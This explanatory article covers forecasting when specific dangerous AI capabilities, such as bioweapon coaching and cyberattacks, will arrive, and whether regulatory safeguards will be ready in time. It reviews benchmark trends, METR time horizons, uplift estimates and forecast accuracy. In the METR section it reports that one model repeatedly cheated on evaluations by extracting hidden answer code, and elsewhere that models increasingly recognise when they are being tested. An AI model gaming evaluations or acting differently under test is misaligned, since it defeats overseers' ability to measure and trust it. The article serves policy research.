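# Forecasting Specific Dangerous AI Capabilities to Give Regulators Early Warning

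## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Forecasting dangerous capabilities means estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will acquire particular abilities that could cause severe harm, such as coaching an amateur through making a pathogen or finding exploitable flaws in software. Supporters want governments to treat these estimates as early warnings, so that officials can prepare a safeguard for each ability before any AI system has it. These forecasts differ from the better-known predictions of when AI will match humans at nearly everything, which usually consist of a single date.

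### One official and one laboratory procedure

A health ministry official in charge of biosecurity might hear from a scientific adviser that AI systems may soon be able to guide people with no laboratory training through growing a dangerous virus, though current systems cannot do this reliably. She would have to decide what to do this year, with a budget to settle, a bill she could put before parliament, and other threats competing for both.

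The official is invented, but her problem is close to a real one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped produce, several AI companies tested new models before release in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released them with additional safeguards.

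The ability in the adviser's warning is a *dangerous capability*, something an AI system can do that could cause or enable severe harm if people misuse it or lose control of it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Schuett and Trager) gives designing chemical weapons and evading human control as other examples. Capabilities can be more or less dangerous, so the official also needs a *capability threshold*, a stated level at which extra safeguards or government action are required. One way to set it is by *uplift*, how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI system than without it. Her threshold might be that novices using the system complete the procedure five times as often as novices who have only a search engine. An *evaluation* tests whether an existing system has reached that level. In this case, it would be a trial with two groups of novices working on a harmless stand-in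 for the virus. The adviser's warning was a forecast, because it was about systems that nobody has built yet and that therefore can't be evaluated.

A *precursor* is a weaker or partial ability expected to appear before the dangerous one. Here it might be the ability to diagnose a failed experiment from a written description. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) includes scores on virology and protocol-debugging tests among the intermediate signs worth predicting.

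*Warning time* is the time from a credible warning to the arrival of the capability, and *response time* is the time from the decision to act until an effective safeguard is in place. Suppose the safeguard is a rule requiring AI companies to check the identity of anyone asking high-risk biology questions. If the capability is 18 months away and the rule takes 24 months to draft, pass and enforce, the safeguard will be six months late even if the official decides today, and later still if she takes longer to decide.

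### Two forecasts for each capability

The proposal is to forecast both when each dangerous capability will arrive and whether the safeguard against it will be working by then. This pairing has a precedent outside AI. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article mainly about environmental, health and safety regulation, argues that managing a risk takes enough knowledge to choose a response and enough legal, political and managerial capacity to carry it out; a government can have one without the other.

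Neither forecast is likely to give a firm date, so the useful quantity is the chance that the capability arrives before the safeguard. The figures below are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Capability arrives in | Chance of arrival then | Chance the rule is still missing then | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Year 2 | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Year 3 | 30% | 40% | 12% |
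| Year 4 or later | 20% | 10% | 2% |

The last column adds up to 58%, so on these numbers the official is more likely than not to face the capability unprotected. If she starts drafting at once, and this cuts the third column to 100%, 40%, 10% and zero, the total falls to 35%, even though the arrival forecast hasn't changed. A health ministry has little influence over when AI companies reach a given capability but a good deal more over its own speed, and the second forecast is meant to show the effect of that speed.

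### What the hope of early warning assumes

The proposal rests on a more ambitious claim, that warning will come gradually enough for governments to meet small problems before large ones. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that if change is gradual, people are more likely to do useful work ahead of time and will probably see low-level versions of a safety problem before extreme ones. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued similarly in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) that slow development lets people correct systems as they go, that systems will probably fail in survivable ways first, and that developers will presumably learn from those failures.

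This reasoning runs together three claims that can come apart: abilities grow gradually, harms grow gradually, and institutions act on what they see.

If abilities grew gradually, systems in the official's case would first explain the procedure, later diagnose a failed attempt, and only after that coach a novice from start to finish. Anderljung and colleagues describe an "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" that gives reasons to doubt this pattern. Researchers have repeatedly seen abilities appear or improve suddenly in new models. They have also drawn new abilities out of existing models by training them further, connecting them to other tools, or wording requests differently. A model that fell short of the threshold in January could therefore cross it in June, even if no new model had been released.

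Harms need not increase steadily as AI abilities do. A novice who gets seven of the ten steps for growing a pathogen right still has no pathogen, and no one else learns of the attempt. AI assistance could therefore improve for years without any publicly known harm, and the first visible event could be an outbreak. The link is probably closer for cyberattacks, since even a clumsy one can steal something and leave traces. Regulators need to determine separately for each danger whether limited harms tend to come first and so serve as warnings.

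Institutions may not respond even when harm grows slowly and visibly. Shah thought they would, citing the large body of research that followed the discovery that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, but expected several colleagues to disagree and to predict that developers would patch the surface fault and release the system again. Garfinkel named climate change as a danger that people saw coming and have not handled sufficiently, but maintained that the forewarning still helped. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that gradual adoption could even lead everyone to dismiss concern as alarmist, because each year of more capable AI without a catastrophe looks like evidence of safety.

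Shah was considering only AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and Garfinkel's remarks about early failures were also about systems that misbehave. A developer has a fair chance of noticing such faults in its own product. The official is worried about a stranger who uses a working product for a bad purpose and hides it. The argument from gradual failure is weaker for this kind of misuse and needs separate evidence.

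### Why one date for general AI helps a regulator little

Many public AI forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do almost everything a human can. If the adviser had forecast that AGI would arrive in 2031, the official would not know whether the virus procedure would come within reach in 2027 or 2033, or which rule to draft.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a forecast date for AGI can be misleading as well as incomplete. People disagree about what would count as AGI, which makes it easy to dismiss any danger associated with it. The bar is also high, so the date seems far off. Yet a malicious expert designing a new bioweapon needs only a model that is strong in biology, and large-scale cyberattacks don't require general intelligence either. The article predicts that the first society-wide dangers will come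 from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. It concedes that some risks, including loss of control, depend on AGI, so the general forecast is still useful for those.

Transformer takes part of its argument from Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk to an audience that mostly expected very powerful AI soon, argued that AI abilities may stay "jagged", or extremely uneven, while the technology goes on improving. Toner's illustration was a set of models that answered about half of a test of PhD-level science questions and struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Particular failures like that one date quickly. The causes Toner proposed should last longer:

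- Developers can train a model hard on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Event planning offers no such check.
- Some work comes with all its context in text, as a body of program code does. Other work depends on knowing which office to ring and which guidance is out of date.
- Some users have opponents trying to make the system fail, and others have none.
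- Physical work lags behind purely mental work, and a good deal of science involves tinkering by hand.

These causes suggest that, of the two dangers at the head of this section, the ability to find flaws in software should mature before the ability to grow a virus, perhaps by years. Finding flaws in software consists almost entirely of text and the results can be checked, whereas growing a virus involves manual work, equipment and the small failures that written protocols leave out. The two abilities also call for different safeguards, managed by different agencies. Toner therefore asks for more attention to the order in which abilities arrive and the gaps between them.

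Toner also said that she had long found talk of timelines to AGI unhelpful because people mean such different things by it. She preferred to ask how crazy things will get, and how soon, which Transformer reports as "timelines till things get crazy". The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related complaint in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, which lists 14 common errors, including using the same words to forecast very different things. Toner's question draws attention to effects on society, but "crazy" is no more exact than "AGI" as something to forecast, and Toner acknowledges that people can measure it in various ways. The question becomes useful to a ministry once somebody replaces "crazy" with a named ability and a threshold.

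The case against the single date would weaken if jaggedness went away. Some people expect AI systems to take over AI research and then fix all their own weak points, and Toner grants that they might be right. Dangerous capabilities would then arrive at around the same time, and the official could infer a great deal about all of them from the date on which AI research is automated.

### Older versions of the problem

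This timing problem predates AI policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people know too little about its harms to justify changing it: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Once the harms are apparent, change has become slow and costly. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the motor car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

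Collingridge would have seen little use in capability forecasts, because he thought early prediction was hopeless. He advised governments to prefer decisions they could cheaply reverse. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list complementary strategies, such as keeping several technical options open and making systems less sensitive to error. Croy replies that reversibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some estimate of how likely and how severe the mistakes will be. Croy also argues that predictions about many technologies can be reliable to varying degrees. Capability forecasting needs only partial reliability, because an official can use a forecast that is merely better than a guess, provided she knows roughly how much better.

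Regulators have also since done better than the dilemma implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that they did well where a technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with pollutants whose chemistry scientists already understood. Among the things they handled worst were "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". AI as a whole fits that description very well. A single named capability, such as helping someone grow a virus, fits it much less, because the virus spreads in the same way whoever helped to grow it. This is perhaps the best reason to break the general question into particular ones. However, the same article notes that regulation usually lagged behind the harm and then caught up, which counts as success only when the damage is not sudden or irreversible. Regulators may not be able to catch up with a pandemic.

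Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone described the same problem in AI in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They wrote that the British government "cannot see advances in AI capabilities coming" and called this the "foresight gap". Three leading AI laboratories had promised the government early access to their models that week. Mulani and Whittlestone thought this insufficient, because access to a finished model comes late and reveals only what officials have the skill to test for. They proposed that laboratories voluntarily report to the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence on each major new model before and during training, and before and after release. The reports would include evaluation results and the amount of computing power used, which helps forecast what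 later models will do. A policy manager and two specialists would read them.

The proposal would give officials better information for forecasting when a dangerous capability will arrive. It would add less warning time than one might hope, because it calls for notice of at least a month before training and a month before release, while the official's identity-checking rule takes two years. The proposal also suggests assurances about how the government would use evaluation results, since a laboratory might otherwise avoid running evaluations that could reveal risks.

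The problem is now called the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. In Collingridge's version, the main danger of waiting is losing control over an established technology, whereas here it is the harm itself. Waiting may not even produce clear evidence, because results in tests before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

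In April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it only when it is too late to act on it, as reported in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

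People who agree on the problem disagree about whether forecasting is the solution. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) rejects what it calls "predict-then-act". It argues that experts' AI timelines differ by orders of magnitude and that even the most likely scenario will probably not happen as predicted, so governments should test whether their powers to respond would work in many possible futures. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that public bodies should design rules that stay usable whether progress slows, continues or speeds up, but should also keep a standing function that monitors particular capabilities.

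The objection is strong against committing a budget on the basis of a single predicted event, but weaker against the official's rule, which would be worth having whether the capability came in one year or in four. The critics see more promise in if-then commitments, under which a developer promises stated safeguards once a model reaches a stated threshold, because nobody then has to predict when that will happen. That works when the safeguard is ready to switch on, but one that takes two years to build must be started two years before the threshold is reached, so somebody still has to estimate the date. Abaluck complains that measured capabilities can be poor proxies for danger, or can show up only after a dangerous change has already taken place.

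## How is the arrival of a specific dangerous ability forecast?

The simplest way to estimate when a dangerous ability will arrive is to extend the past trend in something researchers already measure, such as a test score. For some dangerous abilities no such data exist, so forecasters have to ask people for their judgement. Neither approach shows how much harm the ability would do, which takes a further calculation.

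### Extending a trend in test scores

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. When scores have been rising for a few years, a forecaster can fit a curve to them and extend it to estimate when they will reach a chosen level. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of doing this. The work was part of a project with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

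Each method starts with either the amount of computation used to train a model or the model's release date. Two of the methods predict a benchmark score directly from that input. The other four first predict a measure of general skill, then use it to predict the score. One such measure is the model's Elo rating, a chess-style rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The other, PC-1, is a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks.

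For their real forecasts, the researchers chose to predict a model's Elo rating from its release date, and then its benchmark score from that rating. The first step uses a straight line, z = cx + d, where x is the release date and z the rating. They fitted it only to the *frontier*, the best models available at each date, because those are the most likely to bring new dangers. The second step uses an S-shaped curve, y = σ(ez + f), where y is the benchmark score and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. On this curve, a rise in rating that lifts a score from 40% to 60% would add less than three points to a score of 95%.

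Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods by predicting results that were already known. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next group's results, then added that group to the data and predicted the one after. The table shows the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points, across six benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning.

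| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The chosen chain came second, but the researchers preferred it because almost every leading model has an Elo rating, while many lack the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires, and companies have mostly stopped disclosing how much computation they use. The health official needs a forecast two years ahead, but some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the typical miss of 9.5 points is weak evidence of how far off that forecast would be.

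The forecasts, published in February 2025, covered three benchmarks on which models act as agents, using tools to carry out a task over many steps.

| Benchmark | January 2026, basic tools | January 2026, best tools | Expected date of a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (security challenges) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
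| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0, the expert level, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for the first two benchmarks assume the best tools, and the date for RE-Bench assumes basic ones. Better tools can raise scores substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with the researchers' own simple tools and 62.2% with the best public ones. Misuse forecasts should generally use the higher figure, since a determined attacker will improve the tools too.

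Published results were below one forecast and above another. Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-Bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a little under the 87% expected for January. It had already reported 76.5% on Cybench for Claude Sonnet 4.5, well over the expected 66%, although it allowed the model ten attempts at each challenge. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they had based them almost entirely on models that improved through larger initial training, just as companies were starting to train models to reason at length before answering.

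The main weakness of fitting a curve to past progress is the assumption that whatever drove that progress will continue. Another weakness is that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). An official who set a threshold on one of these benchmarks could find that every new model scores near 100%, so the scores no longer separate the dangerous models from the rest.

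### Measuring an ability by the length of a task

Task length has no built-in maximum. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete. METR first times skilled professionals on a set of software tasks. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time the humans took. The system's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled professional who is new to the project two hours. The system itself usually finishes them much faster.

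Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. If task length keeps doubling every d months, and the dangerous ability corresponds to tasks k times as long as today's, the ability is log₂(k) doublings away, or d × log₂(k) months.

If k is 16, four doublings remain. The ability is 24 months away if d is six months, and 16 months away if d is four. The official's identity-checking rule takes 24 months, so it would be ready just in time in the first case and eight months late in the second. A twofold error in the threshold changes the forecast by only one doubling. If the true threshold is 32 times today's level, the ability would arrive four to six months later.

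Most of the difficulty is in estimating d. In January 2026 METR replaced its task set with a larger one, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR 2026). With k at 16, that revision moves the forecast arrival about four and a half months earlier. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's later estimate as 129 days, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158. METR's newest results appeared in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026). Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months.

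For cyberattacks, the figures come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that uses a stricter standard of 80% success on tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an estimated doubling time of eight months as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026. In the example above, an official who used the first estimate would have expected the ability in 32 months. Three months later, using the second estimate, she would have expected it in less than 19.

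Two more models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than even the faster trend implied. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or an isolated jump, partly because its tasks were too short. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, the longest taking 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. It did so even though AISI limits how much text a model can process per task. This limit keeps results comparable, but it means they understate what the models can do. AISI adds that the trend does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well these abilities would work against defended systems.

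AISI has since built harder tests, called cyber ranges, in which a model attacks a simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by AISI on 1 December, reports that both models broke into AISI's hardest range in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The range has stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in, so success there is better evidence of danger than success in a short exercise. The results are a poor basis for a forecast, though, because they jump from no successes to success in every completed run, with no gradual trend to project forward.

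METR has had a similar problem. It considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable on the task set it used until November, and Metavert notes that only five of that set's 228 tasks were that long. Cheating has made the estimates even less reliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model repeatedly exploited flaws in the test, in one case extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or between four and five doublings, so the choice of scoring rule could shift a forecast by about 18 months.

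The forecast also depends on how reliable the AI must be. In Metavert's figures, the 80% horizon is roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, a difference of two to three doublings. A hacker who can try again after each failure may need only 50% reliability, but a novice growing a virus probably needs much higher reliability because they cannot tell which piece of advice was wrong.

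Critics have also questioned whether task length measures a steady quantity. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans two minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks taking 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easier stretch could predict later doublings too early. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measurements with the task lengths that companies report from their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. That gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months, and Naam argues that it is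 widening.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI capabilities. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a METR employee, says that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. It also says that the employee's forecasts for software looked much too conservative a month after they were made.

The length of the tasks a model can complete is probably a fair guide to its ability to find software flaws, where a computer can check the result and the test resembles the dangerous use. It is a weaker guide to ability at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations in METR's November tests, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Coaching someone through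 a failed laboratory procedure seems closer to this second kind of work, and nobody has a comparable series of measurements for it.

### Turning a fear into a question people can answer

When forecasters lack measurements, they ask people for predictions. The claim that AI will soon help terrorists make viruses is too vague to use as a question, because two people could agree with it but expect different things, and nobody could later show either to be wrong.

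Abaluck lists five things that a question about a catastrophe must specify: the condition under which it applies, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the place, and the part AI must have played. In the worked example, people assume that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. They then estimate the probability that, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people anywhere in the world, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial contributing factor.

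That is a *conditional forecast*, a probability for one event given that another happens, and it concerns harm. The official also needs a question about the ability itself. She might ask whether, by the end of 2027, a randomised trial will show that a public AI system gives novices the fivefold improvement she set as her threshold. She would have to name the body that judges the result and decide how to settle the question if nobody runs a trial. Without a rule for that case, "no" could mean either that the ability is absent or that nobody tested for it. One solution is to ask for the probability of a positive result given that a trial takes place.

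A group can forecast when an ability will arrive by answering the same question for several deadlines. If the group's middle estimates are 20% by the end of the first year, 50% by the end of the second and 80% by the end of the third, the chances of arrival in each year are 20%, 30% and 30%, leaving 20% for later. The first section's table of capability and safeguard dates uses these figures.

The people who answer are usually specialists in the subject, *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments), or both. Specialists know more about laboratories, while superforecasters have more practice at estimating probabilities. Estimates from either group can look more reliable than they are. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, points out that two experts on nuclear terrorism reached vastly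 different conclusions from similar models. Sarma and colleagues argue that too few forecasting questions about advanced AI have known answers for anyone to judge which forecasters are reliable.

Their second complaint is that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether anything she does would change that chance. They recommend asking how the forecast shifts under different policies. In her case, that means asking the question about deaths twice, once assuming the identity-checking rule is in force and once assuming it is not. The difference between the two answers estimates the rule's effect on the probability, although people who find the first probability hard to judge will find the difference even harder.

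### From ability to harm

Predicting deaths from capability test results takes several steps, and researchers have proposed methods for different ones. One method uses benchmarks to estimate uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as the ratio, U, of people's performance with AI to their performance with ordinary tools such as web search. A value of 1 means the AI system adds nothing. If people succeed only with the AI system, the ratio is infinite, and the researchers treat that as a warning that the system has made something newly possible.

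Measuring U takes a trial with human participants, which can last months, and companies release models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest predicting it from public benchmark scores with a regression, a formula fitted to past data:

U = b₁·BM₁ + b₂·BM₂ + … + bₙ·BMₙ

Each BM is a score on one benchmark, and each b is how much uplift rises when that score rises by one point. Suppose past trials had produced the formula U = 0.5 + 0.02·BM₁ + 0.01·BM₂, where 0.5 is an added constant, BM₁ is the score on a biology exam, and BM₂ is the score on a test of following instructions. A model scoring 60 and 50 would have a predicted uplift of 2.2, and a successor scoring 80 and 70 would have 2.8. Officials could then save full trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold.

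These coefficients are invented, because Vaccaro and colleagues proposed the formula without fitting it to data. Their review of existing studies suggests that nobody could fit it well yet. Only five of the nine public evaluations report a ratio, and those ratios range from 0.94 to 2.5 on different tasks. The closest thing to a series comes from an Anthropic exercise in reconstructing a virus, where the ratio was 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. Three results are too few to estimate several coefficients. The formula also applies only to models that already have scores. To forecast further ahead, a forecaster would have to use predicted scores, perhaps from a chain like Apollo's, and any errors in those scores would carry into the forecast.

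Righetti's report covers the next stretch, from uplift to deaths. It deals only with lone attackers or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and leaves out anthrax and attacks by states. The calculation has six inputs:

- the number of people at each level of scientific training
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would still stop
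- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimated each input twice, once for a world without advanced AI help and once for a world in which AI systems have crossed two thresholds. AI systems cross the first if their help enables an extra 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to synthesise influenza in a randomised trial. They cross the second if they help produce attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

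| Quantity | Without AI coaching | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Science graduates able to make a virus | 1% | 11% |
| All people able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of such an epidemic in a year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Deaths if an epidemic takes off | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

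Expected deaths are an average over all the ways a year might go, and nearly all of those involve no attack. Righetti equates the increase of 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion in damage. If AI or other tools also helped attackers discover new viruses, the total could reach 50,000. All these figures assume that nobody adds further safeguards.

The ranges are so wide that the top of the first column's range for the yearly chance, 1.4%, is higher than the central estimate in the second. The increase between the columns may be more reliable than the figures in either one, because both use the same estimates of how an epidemic would start and how many people it would kill. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar middle estimates, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Their agreement is somewhat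 reassuring, though they were responding to a calculation that Righetti had already laid out. The least certain input is perhaps the share of people who would attempt an attack. Righetti puts it at about three in ten million a year for people with doctorates in laboratory biology and lower for everyone else, but bioterrorist attacks have been too rare to check these numbers.

The official can still use the result to compare the harms of different choices. If her rule prevented half of the 12,000 additional deaths expected each year, it would save 6,000 lives a year, and an eight-month delay would mean about 4,000 more deaths. She could repeat the calculation with much lower numbers to see whether the rule was still worth having.

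### Forecasts made by AI systems

Panels of experts are slow and expensive, while an AI system can answer thousands of questions and revise its answers daily. ForecastBench, a public benchmark, tracks how accurate AI forecasts are. It uses the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

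Abaluck's June 2026 analysis of ForecastBench data found that the best AI models had become about as accurate as the median member of the public but were still less accurate than superforecasters. The comparison is indirect because humans answered only one set of questions, in July 2024. Abaluck linked their scores to newer models' scores through two older models that had also answered later sets. The analysis predates GPT-6 Astra, and the gap with superforecasters may since have narrowed or closed.

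A faster way to test a new model is to ask it about past events whose outcomes the tester already knows. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) introduces a system in which a model researches each question using only an archive and web pages from before a chosen date. The events must have happened after the model's training, since a model trained on text about an outcome can recall it instead of forecasting it.

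Good results on either kind of test would not prove that AI systems can forecast dangerous abilities. Half of a model's ForecastBench score comes from questions about published data series and half from questions on prediction markets. Neither kind of question is much like asking when a novice will first be able to grow a virus. Abaluck proposes first testing the forecasting models on nearer events, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Under this proposal, the forecasting models would have access to the companies' code and research notes, which might give them an advantage over any outsider. Until the models forecast as well as superforecasters, Abaluck would also use forecasts from superforecasters, who take longer.

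## How accurate have these forecasts been?

By late 2026, outcomes were known for very few forecasts about dangerous AI capabilities: about five questions from the main forecasting studies, plus a dozen about a single laboratory trial. AI systems generally reached high test scores about when forecasters expected or much earlier, but they helped beginners in the laboratory less than forecasters expected.

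### Predictions for the end of 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, ran a public survey on how far AI would get by the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that analysed the results with the organisers, found that 73% reported some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One would expect such a group to overestimate progress.

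| Benchmark | Best score given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The group was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and somewhat too optimistic about a third. Its largest error was on Cybench, the only one of the five that directly measures a dangerous capability, where its forecast of 62% was 20 points too low. The survey was partly responsible. The organisers gave 35% as the best existing score, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If forecasters had added the same 27 points to the correct figure, they would have predicted 72%, halving the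 error.

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations forecasters wrote and found two likely causes for the rest. Some forecasters had judged by how hard the benchmark looked instead of extending the trend in its scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because it would invite scrutiny. This second mistake was about what companies would disclose rather than what their models could do.

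The curves that Pimpale and colleagues fitted made nearly the same errors as the survey. Their forecasts for January 2026 were within four points of the survey's medians on both SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench. An official who consulted both sets of forecasts might have taken their agreement as a sign that they were reliable.

The forecast for FrontierMath was accurate in large part because of timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. That was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered in the weeks before the announcement. About two-thirds of the ranked forecasters answered after the announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

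The survey also asked about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models would be without safeguards. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance that the rating for acting autonomously would too. They gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. Epoch AI counts all three increases as having happened. The forecasts' Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. The average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the score for answering 50% to every question.

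That poor average depends on one disputed result. After OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected in May to mark the biological question "ambiguous". Epoch AI later counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old definition. Under that definition, a model is high-risk if it gives meaningful help to anyone with basic training who wants to create a biological threat. Without that question the average is 0.14, which is clearly better than guessing. A company's rating is also only indirect evidence of what a beginner could do with the model.

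Forecasters predicted AI's effects in the world less accurately than they predicted most of the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did, so a regulator counting on public alarm to speed up legislation would have expected too much of it.

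### Older and newer forecasts of test scores

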